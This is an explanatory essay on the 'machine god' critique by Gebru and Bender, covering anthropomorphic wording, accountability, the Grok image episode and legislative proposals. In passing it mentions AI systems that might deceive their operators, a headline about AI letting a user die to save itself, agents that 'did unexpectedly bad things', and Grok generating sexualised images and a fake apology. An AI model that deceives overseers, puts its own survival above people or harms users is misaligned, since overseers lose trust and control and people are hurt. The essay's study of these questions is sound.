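# The "machine god" critique of AI extinction warnings, and whether human-like language hides the people who build AI

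## The dispute, the people in it and the words they use

The "machine god" critique holds that talk of machine minds, and of a coming artificial intelligence (AI) that will save or destroy humanity, shifts responsibility from the companies that build and sell AI systems to the machines. Its best-known proponents are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily M. Bender. The people they criticise include company executives and academics who warn that AI could cause human extinction. Many of those academics answer that the danger is real regardless of who benefits from talk about it.

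Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take a harmful dose of a drug. One newspaper writes that "the chatbot gave dangerous advice", and another that "the company released a chatbot that produces dangerous advice". Both are true, but only the second mentions the company, so its readers are more likely to wonder what the company tested before the release.

The same choice of wording arises with a real failure. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, recount how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. It is fair to describe this as "The software mistranslated a greeting" or as "Facebook offered its users a translator that makes such mistakes in fluent Hebrew, and police arrested a man because of one".

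### Language models, AGI and existential risk

Most of the systems in the dispute are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers split a huge body of writing into tokens (words or parts of words) and have the program predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, they adjust the program's parameters (its internal numbers) to give the right token a higher probability next time. To produce text, the finished model computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. "Large" refers to both the parameters and the training text. Bender and colleagues list 340 million parameters for Google's BERT in 2019 and 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Companies now also train the models on human ratings of answers or on tasks with checkable results, and connect them to tools such as web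 browsers, so "predicting the next word" describes the start of training better than the finished product.

The 2021 paper goes well beyond this definition. People make sense of text by guessing what its writer believes and intends, and they do this by habit even when there is no writer. The paper argues that a language model has learned only from the forms of language and has no access to meaning, so it strings words together by probability. The paper therefore calls it a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance. People still dispute whether that description was ever a good one, or still is, but much of the critique doesn't depend on it. The man in the translation case, for example, would have spent the same time in custody whether or not the software understood Arabic in some deeper sense.

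AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks. There is no agreed test for it. Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, gives the company's definition in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push* as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans in most economically valuable work". She objects that the concept has no scientific grounding. "Superintelligence" is the usual word for AI far beyond human ability.

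An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the existential risk. Musk replied that climate change would not kill every human, and that AI could. By Musk's standard, a catastrophe that killed a billion people might not qualify, which partly explains why the two camps rank dangers so differently.

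Anthropomorphism is the habit of ascribing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to things that are not human, as in "The model wants to please its users." Agentive wording is a looser category that covers any sentence that makes the AI the doer of an action. The two often occur together, but they don't have to. "The storm killed twelve people" makes the storm a doer without crediting it with intentions. "The chatbot gave dangerous advice" does a little of both, since advice is something people give. Critics tend to object to both at once, but one could mislead readers while the other is harmless.

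### Four meanings of "responsible"

The question "Who was responsible for the arrest?" has several correct answers because "responsible" has several meanings, and people debating AI shift between them.

"Responsible" can mean having caused something. In that sense the translation program was responsible, along with Facebook, which offered it, and the police, who acted on its translation. It can also mean being to blame, which requires that somebody did wrong or was careless, such as an engineer who knew about such errors and kept quiet, or an officer who never thought to ask an Arabic speaker. Accountability is having to answer for an outcome and bear its consequences. It can fall on people who are not to blame, as when a minister resigns over a mistake by an official they never met. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or put it right, and some areas of law place it on a manufacturer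 even when nobody was careless.

A program can cause harm, but nobody can hold it accountable by making it resign or pay damages. When a risk researcher writes that an AI system might deceive its operators, the researcher is usually describing a cause, but a critic may read the sentence as assigning blame, or worry that the public will. Someone who insists that machines do nothing and only people act has a strong case about accountability, but overlooks that the software's behavior is part of why the harm happened and that its makers may not have foreseen that behavior.

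### From a paper at Google to the extinction statement

Gebru was born in Ethiopia, came to the United States as a teenager and earned a doctorate at Stanford. In 2018, according to *Timnit Gebru*, a short biography from her publisher, Verso, she became co-lead of Google's AI ethics team. The computer scientist Margaret Mitchell led the team with her. Gebru was known for her work on harms that AI systems were already causing, above all a 2018 study of facial recognition software that misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time and made almost no errors on white men.

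In 2020 the two of them worked with Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, on a paper about language models. They discussed the energy used in training, the biases in text collected from the internet, and datasets too big for anyone to document. They also warned that fluent machine-made text can enter a conversation with no person or organisation answering for what it says. Google, whose search engine relied on such models, told the team to withdraw the paper.

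Both sides agree on much of what followed. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page response to the objections, and that a vice-president replied by asking her to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or removed the authors' names. According to The New Republic's *Who Gets a Say in Our Dystopian Tech Future?*, Gebru then offered to take her name off if Google explained how it had reviewed the paper and set out a process for future reviews, and said she would otherwise leave at a later date. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women at Google and their allies, telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference".

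Google refused the conditions and wrote that it was "accepting your resignation immediately, effective today", according to Gebru's quotation of the email, which Business Insider reproduces. The company said it was acting immediately because of her message to the mailing list. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, defended the review in a message to staff, printed in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the team had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although the company required two weeks for review, and that the paper ignored newer research on making models efficient and less biased. Gebru denied that the work was careless, saying that the paper included 128 citations and that she had sent it to many of the people it cited.

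Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She had offered to leave at a later date, on certain conditions, and Google accepted the offer without the conditions and on a date it chose. Here too, the choice of verb presents the departure as either her act or Google's. By mid-December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition that called the affair "unprecedented research censorship". In February 2021, NDTV reported, Dean apologized to staff for how he had handled it. Google fired Mitchell within hours of that apology, and a spokesperson told VentureBeat it was for multiple violations of the company's code of conduct.

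The paper came out in March 2021 with four names on it, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender (2021) credits seven people, including Mitchell, in the lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. For the critics, the episode was first-hand evidence of a company deciding what its own researchers could publish about its product, though it is weaker evidence about whether the paper was right.

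Later in 2021 Gebru set up the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which takes no direction from any technology company. She told Fortune (2022) that she had spent much of her time at Google trying to change other people's behaviour and now wanted to think about what to build. Some of DAIR's research is about the badly paid workers AI companies depend on. Gebru told Time that many people would like to imagine that "the machine is sentient and that there are no humans involved", and she called this part of an effort to hide what goes on. The sociologist Alex Hanna left Google to become DAIR's director of research and later wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with Bender. Gebru and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who once worked within the existential-risk movement and turned against it, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they say drive the pursuit of AGI.

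The people who warn of extinction are a more mixed group than the critics' language sometimes suggests. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are academics whose research on neural networks made today's systems possible, and both now warn about where it leads. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence at all. Some executives voice the same fear while running AI companies. In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, who has written a history of the AI company DeepMind, points out that two of its founders met at a lecture on safety, that the early talks about founding OpenAI were about being safer than DeepMind, and that Anthropic's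 founders left OpenAI because they thought it not safe enough. An outsider might understandably take the warnings and the business for one project, but Yudkowsky and Soares want that business shut down.

Two statements in 2023 made a quarrel among specialists public. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk and Bengio signed it, and it eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but no leading lab paused. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major replied within days (DAIR, 2023), agreeing with some of the letter's recommendations but rejecting its picture of the danger.

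The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, appeared on 30 May and was a single sentence. It put "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bender answered, in remarks Goudarzi (2023) quotes, that "AI bros" were shouting "Look a monster!" to distract people from practices such as data theft and energy use, and that the public should pull off the mask as in a Scooby-Doo cartoon. Hendrycks had presented concern about immediate harms and concern about extinction as compatible. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, and asked governments and industry to confront the threat to human existence as well.

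The positions have changed little since. On 30 September 2026, in a month when extinction warnings were widely reported, Gebru received a Right Livelihood Award, an annual prize that the philanthropist Jakob von Uexkull founded in 1980 for work towards a more just and peaceful world. Right Livelihood honoured her for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence", according to its *2026 Announcement* (2026). The foundation chose her and three other laureates from 200 nominations, as Associated Press reported in *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). The prize shows that the critique has gained recognition well beyond a conference paper, but it isn't evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

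### Two arguments under one name

The machine-god critique contains two arguments. The first is that sentences that give AI systems thoughts and intentions, or simply make them the doers, leave out the people who built and sold them, which makes it harder to hold those people to account. The second is that companies serve their own interests by saying they are creating an all-powerful mind that will bring either paradise or extinction. Gebru told Duran that the companies' hidden message is that they are the good people, and that we will get utopia if we let them control the machine god and an apocalypse if we refuse. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), she adds that, to escape liability under existing law, firms present faulty products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to police themselves.

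Gebru and Bender hold both views, and the two support each other, since a machine that people already describe as a mind is easier to imagine as a god. But neither implies the other. The wording argument applies fully to the Facebook translator, though nobody made prophecies about it. People can also tell the machine-god story in language that names the builders. A chief executive who announces that "our company will build a system that outperforms every human being, and we may kill you all in the process" names the company in each clause but is still telling the machine-god story.

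Real people divide roughly this way. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a builder as the subject of its first clause, and someone who believes it can still want newspapers to write "the company released" instead of "the chatbot decided". Hao is closer to the opposite position. She describes the movements behind AGI as "quasi-religious", but in the same Democracy Now! interview she says that models "spew lots of medical misinformation", which makes the model the actor and mentions no company. The rest of the interview makes clear that she isn't excusing OpenAI.

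## The argument that human-like language hides the builders

In May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Gebru argued that calling language models intelligent lets companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". She said people should instead describe any capabilities the models have. She was responding to the journalist Julia Angwin, who had asked her to explain the phrase "stochastic parrots" in The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

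The rest of the interview shows that the responsibility Gebru had in mind is mostly a duty to take care beforehand, and that blame after an accident is only one way of enforcing it. Gebru used to design electronic circuits. A circuit designer reads a component's datasheet before choosing it. There the manufacturer lists the tests it has run and the uses it advises against (a part may be fine for railways but not for life support). AI companies, she said, release their models with nothing of the kind. Their managers have a reason not to look for problems, because they have to fix any they find. She compared this to a drug company that skips the tests for side effects so as not to discover any, and she asked for a law that makes companies prove they have done the testing.

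In March 2023 Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and McMillan-Major made the same argument against the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which had warned of "powerful digital minds". In a statement published by DAIR, they wrote that such language makes people believe there is a sentient being behind machine-made text. They argued that people then trust the text too readily and attribute actions to the system rather than its builders. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to take responsibility for their products' output.

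Bender has since developed the argument in more detail with Nanna Inie of the IT University of Copenhagen, in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026). They complain that companies chose the vocabulary ("reasoning", "hallucinating", "intelligence" itself) and that journalists mostly adopted it. In their view, this vocabulary oversells the products and presents a world in which developers don't answer for output that is wrong or, in some cases, deadly.

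### The argument step by step

None of these writers lays the argument out as a chain, but it seems to need five links:

1. Human-like wording presents an AI system as the one that acts.
2. Readers take this up and come to see the system as an agent in its own right.
3. When something goes wrong they blame the system, and therefore blame its builder less.
4. A builder who gets less blame comes under less pressure to answer for the harm.
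5. Companies gain from this and so encourage the wording.

The five steps are claims about what happens, so researchers can test them by counting words in newspapers, running experiments on readers and looking at how courts and regulators treat companies. Whether builders ought to answer for their products is a separate, moral question, and hardly anyone in this dispute says they shouldn't.

Grammar gives some support to the first step of the argument. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" requires a speaker, so the reader has to treat ChatGPT as one. They add that grammar may only strengthen a habit people already have.

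Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University, with two colleagues, searched more than 20 billion words of English-language news for mental verbs such as "learns" and "knows" paired with "AI" or "ChatGPT". They were surprised to find that the pairing was infrequent, according to SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really "Know" Anything?* (2026). A search for mental verbs misses sentences like "ChatGPT helps students", which credit the software with an action but no thoughts, and Bender and Inie call that kind pervasive. The result counts against the idea that newspapers often describe AI as thinking, but they may still often describe it as acting.

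The most direct test of whether human-like wording influences readers comes from the critics themselves. For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues, including Bender, invented sixteen products, among them a legal adviser, a driverless vehicle and an app for diagnosing skin problems. They wrote two short descriptions of each, one in human-like language and one without it. The 954 participants saw the products in pairs, with only one of each pair described in human-like language, and chose between them. If the wording mattered much, people should have favoured that product. Participants asked about trusting a product for their own use chose the one described in human-like language in 2,544 of 4,985 cases (51%), a margin that chance could easily produce.

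In the first round, products described with words for thinking did better than those described with the other kind of wording. The team then swapped the wording between products for a second round, and the same products (recommendation systems and personal assistants) still did better, even without the words for thinking. Some participants said they distrusted both products and had picked the one they thought was less bad.

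The experiment measured trust in imaginary products, and human-like language could lead someone to see a product as the one acting without making them trust it more. But the 2026 op-ed states flatly that such language "promotes misplaced trust", and the best evidence its two writers have gathered gives this claim little support, at least for descriptions of under 80 words. They do cite other research in which people associated the label "artificial intelligence" with more competence than labels such as "decision support systems".

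People can blame a machine without blaming its builder any less. Blaming the machine spares the builder only if blame is a fixed sum, so that any share the machine receives reduces the company's. When a dog bites a child, people may call the dog vicious and be all the angrier with the owner who let it off the lead. Likewise, a reader who decides that a chatbot manipulates people might think worse of the company that sells it. Inie and colleagues mention research suggesting that people are wary of holding technology too accountable once somebody has been harmed, and add that the matter is not well understood. Experiments on blame are needed to find out whether readers blame the company less when they blame the machine.

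A company can also shift blame onto its users, which does not require portraying the machine as having a mind. In November 2025, an item in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the newsletter that Bender writes with Hanna and others, accused OpenAI of doing this over its chatbot's bad legal and medical advice.

Blame is also only weakly related to accountability. A company can owe damages for a fault that angered nobody, and public fury doesn't always lead to consequences for a company.

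It is easier to show that companies encourage human-like wording than to show why. Inie and Bender returned to the subject with the linguist Peter Zukerman in the journal *First Monday* in 2026. Their paper cites many studies that describe human-like presentation as a deliberate way to raise users' trust, according to a reader's summary (Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*). The desire to sell more is enough to explain the wording, which could weaken accountability even if nobody at the company ever thought about blame.

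Treating a model's output as testimony can also work against the company that built it. In a lawsuit against Google, lawyers for the publishers Hachette and Cengage accused the company of training its Gemini models on copyrighted books, and quoted as evidence an output in which Gemini "confirmed" that its training data included a particular novel. Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, points out that a model has no access to its training data once training is over, so the output is very weak evidence.

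### The kinds of wording and their replacements

Inie and colleagues started in 2024 with four kinds of human-like wording, which they drew from earlier research. To judge which words belonged under two of them, cognition and communication, they used a linguistic database called FrameNet. For each word, FrameNet lists the situation it describes and the roles in that situation. "Imagine", for instance, describes a state of awareness and needs somebody who is aware, so a sentence that puts a computer in that role treats the computer as a thinker. By 2026 the four kinds had become eight. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, turned them into a guide for general readers, which came out in Bender's newsletter on 25 June. The main kinds are these:

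| Kind of wording | Example | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | "speech recognition" | "automatic transcription" |
| Emotion | "ChatGPT struggles to do this" | none, since on their view a computer has no emotions to describe |
| Agency | "ChatGPT assisted students" | "the students used ChatGPT" |
| Communication | "prompt" and "answer" | "text input" and "output" |
| Human or collaborator role | "tutor", "co-creator" | words for a tool or product that people use |
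| Names | "Claude" | "Anthropic's conversation simulator" |

The remaining kinds are the products of cognition, such as "skills", and biological metaphors, such as "neural network".

Some of the replacements are subtle. They prefer to say that a model "reflects" bias, which points the reader to the data, because "shows" makes the model sound like a person with an attitude. They would say that a chatbot is "good for" something, which describes its use to people, but not "good at" something, which credits it with a skill. They replace "hallucination" with "undesirable output" because software that perceives nothing can't misperceive. They also give a technical reason, which is that a language model produces true and false sentences by the same process, and only the people reading them can tell the difference.

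Bender and Inie concede that some of the new phrases are clunky, but see a benefit in having to stop and think. They call an "AI agent" (a language model that can use other software, for example to book flights or make purchases) a "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". They like the name partly because its initials can be turned into "PUSMic", and they invite readers to suggest something better. Freire and colleagues use "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while people set its objectives and limits. That term seems more useful, since some developers do verify what their agents produce.

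One commenter below Hackaday's *How To Talk To A Machine Without Anthropomorphising It* (2026), an article recommending the guide, objected that most of the replacements are wrong or so general that they lose the meaning. "Automatic transcription" is clearer than the phrase it replaces, but the objection is fair for "undesirable output", which could mean that a chatbot cited a court case that never existed, insulted a customer or explained how to make a poison. A lawyer checking a brief needs to know which of these to look for, so "a citation to a case that doesn't exist" would be better than either "undesirable output" or the term it replaces.

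A more important gap for the argument about builders is that most of the replacements remove the mind from the sentence without adding a builder. Replacing "image recognition" with "image labelling" still doesn't name a company. In Glessmer's summary, Inie, Zukerman and Bender replace "the model consumes data" with "data is used in setting model weights", which doesn't mention who collected the data or set the weights. The guide's entries on agency do add people, but in "the students used ChatGPT" those people are users rather than builders.

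The advice to avoid the word "AI" for any particular system does more to reveal the companies involved. Bender's (2026) encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* traces the term to a proposal that John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote to fund a summer project in 1956. They needed one name for a mix of research topics. The term now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, match photographs of faces and produce text, although these have little in common. When a face-matching product misidentifies a suspect, a headline that names the product instead of "AI" lets readers find out who sells it. The habit of saying "AI" is hard to break, though. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Ball that she still has to search her drafts for "AI" used as a noun.

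### One news story, written twice

In January 2026 newspapers across the world reported that people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of women and underage girls without their consent. Several days later, Newsweek ran the headline "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls", and CNBC reported that the bot was fixing its lapses. According to Ball, a user had asked Grok to generate a "heartfelt apology", and Reuters apparently took the resulting text for a statement. Reuters put it in a story that it later amended, and other newsrooms followed. xAI had issued no such statement, and its press office had sent Reuters a stock reply, "legacy media lies".

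An invented paragraph in the style of that coverage might read:

> Elon Musk's chatbot Grok has apologised for creating a sexualised image of two young girls. Grok said it deeply regretted the incident, which it put down to a failure in its safeguards, and promised that xAI was working to prevent another.

By Bender and Inie's method it becomes something like this:

People have used Grok, a text and image generator from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of women and underage girls. xAI has not explained why its product can do this, and answered questions from Reuters with "legacy media lies". A user also prompted Grok for a "heartfelt apology", and the software generated the text of one.

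The second version is over 50% longer than the first and would be hard to fit into a headline, but it is a much better report. Readers learn from it that nobody at xAI has apologised or promised anything. It omits the two girls and the failed safeguards because the first version took those details from Grok's text, and Grok can't investigate what happened to it.

The new version opens with "people", though, meaning the users. A company might welcome that, since it makes the product look like a neutral tool that was misused. Someone who wants readers to think about xAI would write that xAI released a generator that makes such images on request. Both sentences make humans the agents, as the guide recommends, and the guide gives no reason to choose one over the other.

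The Guardian's line on the affair is even more awkward for the argument: "xAI says it is working to improve systems after lapses in safeguards." The sentence names the company and would pass any check for human-like words, but it was false, because xAI had not said this. Bender and Inie could fairly answer that the mistake began earlier, when reporters mistook a program for a speaker. Even so, the reporters needed to ask who had written the text and why, and checking their wording against a list would not have led them to ask.

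Describing an event as something people did can even make a report untrue. In August 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a security incident at OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face as the rise and fall of three "secret AI civilizations". In a post, Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called this "dangerously misleading" because of its human language (Hurley, 2026, *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*). But in the same post Seth wrote that OpenAI's agents "did unexpectedly bad things". He still described the agents as acting, and it is hard to see how he could have avoided it. "OpenAI's staff used agents to do bad things" would imply that the staff intended something that surprised them. "OpenAI ran agents that did unexpectedly bad things" names the company and still makes clear that the behaviour was unexpected. Whether writers should also say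 what the agents wanted is a separate dispute.

### Earlier versions of the complaint

Bender and Inie trace their history back to 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues for using what he called "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic here is a name a programmer gives part of a program to remember what it does. McDermott wrote that a researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND assumes what needs to be proved, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He advised naming the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anybody could still believe that it understood something. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later included wishful mnemonics in a list of fallacies in thinking about AI, as the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts.

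McDermott was worried about scientists fooling themselves, and he doesn't mention companies or blame in the passage. He also leaves open that the name might be deserved, since the researcher is guilty only "until proven innocent" and G0034 could turn out to do some part of what people mean by understanding. Bender and Inie quote the passage with approval but are stricter than McDermott. They hold that even flawless performance of a task that people associate with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent, so on their view a program can't earn the name in the usual way, by performing well.

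The argument's concern with accountability goes back to Helen Nissenbaum, who warned in 1996 that four barriers were weakening it as societies came to rely on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with three colleagues, restates them for machine learning. One is "many hands", meaning that so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is at fault. Another is "bugs", the developers' habit of dismissing errors as unavoidable. The third is that people use the computer as a scapegoat, blaming it as if it were a moral agent. The fourth is that companies own software without accepting liability for it.

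Bender and Inie's argument concerns the use of AI as a scapegoat. Even if every journalist adopted their guide, hundreds of engineers would still share the work on a model, developers would call some errors unavoidable, and companies would write contracts that disclaim liability. Scapegoating still matters, but these other obstacles limit how much accountability better wording could restore.

More recent writers have combined the two worries. Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl argued in 2020 that AI is an ideology rather than a technology, one that can distract from "the responsibility of humans". In 2022 Emily Tucker, who directs the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, announced that the centre would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". Francis Hunger proposed a replacement vocabulary in *Unhype Artificial 'Intelligence'! A proposal to replace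 the deceiving terminology of AI*, and Inie and colleagues took their category of agency from Hunger's "active verbs". Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, an op-ed for the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, warns journalists that human terms can exaggerate the threat from AI.

### The people behind the machine

Bender also claims that talking about machines as if they were people damages how we see people. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'* (2024), she counts three things as dehumanisation: failing to perceive someone as fully human, treating someone accordingly, and being treated that way. On this definition, a fully human person has all human rights and an inner life and point of view equal to anyone else's.

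Neuroscientists use the computer as a working metaphor for the brain, and they argue about how far it holds. Technology companies reverse the metaphor and describe the computer as a brain. Bender agrees with the researchers Alexis Baria and Keith Cross that this exchange credits computers with more wisdom, and human minds with less complexity, than they deserve. In her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender, 2026), she quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who complained in 1985 that people who talk about machines in human terms begin to talk about humans in mechanical ones. His example was writing on computer-assisted learning that reduced education to the training of reflexes.

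Bender experienced a version of this after she coined "stochastic parrot", when people began asking how they could know that she wasn't one. She now refuses to talk to anyone who won't take her humanity as a starting point. Some of those people may have been sincerely asking what would count as evidence of understanding, but it's easy to see why she tired of the question. Her evidence for the general claim consists of cases like these. They show that some people move from one way of talking to the other, but not how many do or whether it changes how they treat anyone.

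Bender's argument is stronger when it concerns the workers. People label the data for AI systems, evaluate the output, filter out violent and abusive material, and step in when the software fails. Technology companies outsource much of this work through online platforms, where a client sees a worker as an ID number and can call on that worker through a software interface, like any other component. Bender calls this "ghost work", a term from the researchers Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri. A customer who believes that the machine thinks for itself has no reason to suspect that these workers exist.

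However, companies don't hide all of these workers. In the 2026 lecture, Bender notes that OpenAI advertised the 260 physicians it consulted for ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. The physicians' work was also data labour, since they annotated 600,000 of the model's outputs, but doctors give a product more prestige than content moderators on piece rates.

The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest gives the broadest version of the idea. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2026) treats AI as a relationship in which an artefact appears to do human mental work. This includes even the abacus, along with the alarm clock, which replaced the "knocker-upper", a person whose job was to wake people. Guest argues that every such system involves human thinking somewhere, and that talk that obscures this makes the systems harder to criticise.

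Naming the company, as in "OpenAI released a chatbot", hides the labellers as much as "the chatbot answered" does, so a writer who wants readers to know about them has to mention them. The labellers also complicate the slogan that accountability lies with the builders. Someone who labels images for a few cents each has helped build the system, but no critic wants that person to answer for what it does. The critics mean the people who decide what to build and when to sell it.

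### Advice to lawmakers

In 2026 two Washington organisations turned the argument into proposals for legislation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns on privacy, was the first, in January. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) urge people to treat chatbots as "products—not people". They also collect headlines that do the opposite, such as "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself". They suggest replacing "The chatbot changed its mind" with "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs". The new wording no longer implies that the chatbot has a mind, but it still presents the chatbot as the one acting and doesn't mention the company.

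They put more weight on legal liability than on changing vocabulary. EPIC has drafted a model law, the People-First Chatbot Bill, which treats chatbots as products and makes developers liable for the harm their chatbots cause. The bill would also address a difficulty in EPIC's own explanation of the technology. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji write that false output is an inevitable result of how language models work, but a company could say the same to excuse itself. Nissenbaum called this kind of excuse "bugs". It fails if the law holds the seller responsible for a dangerous product whether or not the fault was avoidable.

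The Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation, examined the wording of laws in *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026). Some bills and statutes refer to tools that "make" consequential decisions. Brookings recommends using verbs for operations that somebody can check, such as "classify", "score" and "rank", and keeping "decide" for human or institutional acts that have legal or material effects. Instead of saying "AI verifies identity", a law should name the contractor that deploys the face-matching software, the developer that trained it, the data and the threshold for a match. Likewise, an agency buying a system should specify the image conditions and the tolerable error rate, because it can't reject a bad system if it only ordered one able to "see an apple". Brookings also wants lawmakers to ask whether a given product needs a human-like voice or persona,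 especially in fields such as mental health and education.

The wording argument is strongest for statutes, because their wording creates legal duties. If a statute doesn't say who must test a system, a regulator may have nobody to fine. A newspaper sentence with the machine as its subject, by contrast, affects accountability only if it changes how people assign blame, which is uncertain. Even for statutes, Brookings expects more precise drafting to improve results only "at the margin", and many state laws already name who must test, disclose and monitor.

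Careful legal drafting can make clear who "decided" something that software carried out. Suppose a benefits office runs software that scores claims for fraud and stops payments overnight, before any official has looked at them. Under a law drafted as Brookings suggests, the office decided to stop the payments when it set the threshold and let the scores take effect. That would hold even though officials could say, with some truth, that no one decided to cut off a particular claimant.

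## The argument that the machine-god story serves the companies

Gebru uses "machine god" for a way of building AI as well as for a prophecy about it. In *Frugal AI*, an interview for the AI Now Institute, Gebru (2026) says the industry takes as much data and as large a model as possible and tries "to do everything all at once". She says the companies hope to create "a digital machine god" this way.

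She points out that engineers don't usually work like this. Nobody sets out to build a single vehicle that can carry one passenger, a hundred passengers or a helicopter, by land and by sea. She says someone who wants to help radiologists should collect the right images and train a model to estimate how likely a tumour is, without promising a "superhuman doctor". Her favourite examples are small organisations that work on particular languages. Te Hiku Media in New Zealand gathers data to help revive the Māori language, and it refused to license that data to an American company because its work has to serve Māori people first. Lesan works on Ethiopian languages, and Ghana NLP works on Ghanaian ones.

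The experience of such groups is also Gebru's most concrete evidence that the story benefits the companies. After Meta announced No Language Left Behind, a model it said could translate two hundred languages, 55 of them African, potential investors told some of these small groups to close, saying Facebook had solved the problem. According to Gebru, people at OpenAI warned the groups that the company would soon put them out of business and that they would do better to sell it their data. Potential customers told them to come back when they covered more languages.

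Gebru works with these organisations and is reporting what they told her. She doesn't compare the translations either, so the investors may have been right about some languages. But it is plausible that when a company says its model will soon do everything, anyone who does one thing finds it harder to raise money. This can happen without any talk of paradise or extinction. Gebru proposes that the small groups share data and offer customers a single interface. DAIR is also building its own computing cluster for a one-off $400,000, because renting the equivalent from a cloud company would cost almost $2 million a year.

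### Testing a system that has no defined task

Gebru also argues that a machine god can never be safe because it can't be properly tested. To test a product, an engineer needs to know what people will put into it, what should come out, and how the two should be related. With speech recognition this is clear, because a recording goes in and the spoken words should come out. ChatGPT accepts almost any input and can produce almost any output, so nobody can specify the right output or which uses a test should cover. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper Gebru wrote with Torres, Jaiswal (2025) reports their conclusion that nobody can devise proper tests to show which uses suit such a system. On this view, a chatbot's maker doesn't know enough about the product to write the kind of warning that a circuit component's datasheet carries.

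Gebru's example is Whisper, OpenAI's model for transcribing and translating speech, which some doctors use for patient notes. In one case she retells, somebody said something like "I think he was wearing a necklace", and Whisper's transcript said the man was holding "a terror knife" and had killed a bunch of people. She says older speech recognition made plenty of mistakes but didn't make up whole passages. Whisper can do so because it generates a transcript one token at a time, much as a chatbot generates an answer, with the recording as a guide. Where the recording is silent or unclear, it may continue with plausible text. Gebru adds that users don't save the recording, so nobody can check the transcript against it.

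This example shows that a new design can bring a new kind of fault, but Whisper can still be tested. Transcription is a defined task, so people could tell that the killing was invented. A hospital could run Whisper on a thousand recordings that already have correct transcripts, count the invented sentences, and decline to buy the product if there were too many. Throwing away the recordings makes later checks impossible, and would be a bad idea with any transcription software.

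People who defend testing general systems say much the same about chatbots. A tester can find out whether a system does a particular harmful thing without listing everything the system is for, just as a laptop manufacturer can test whether the battery catches fire without defining the laptop's task. Pharmacists can mark a chatbot's answers to thousands of questions about doses, and chemists can try to get it to give instructions for a nerve agent.

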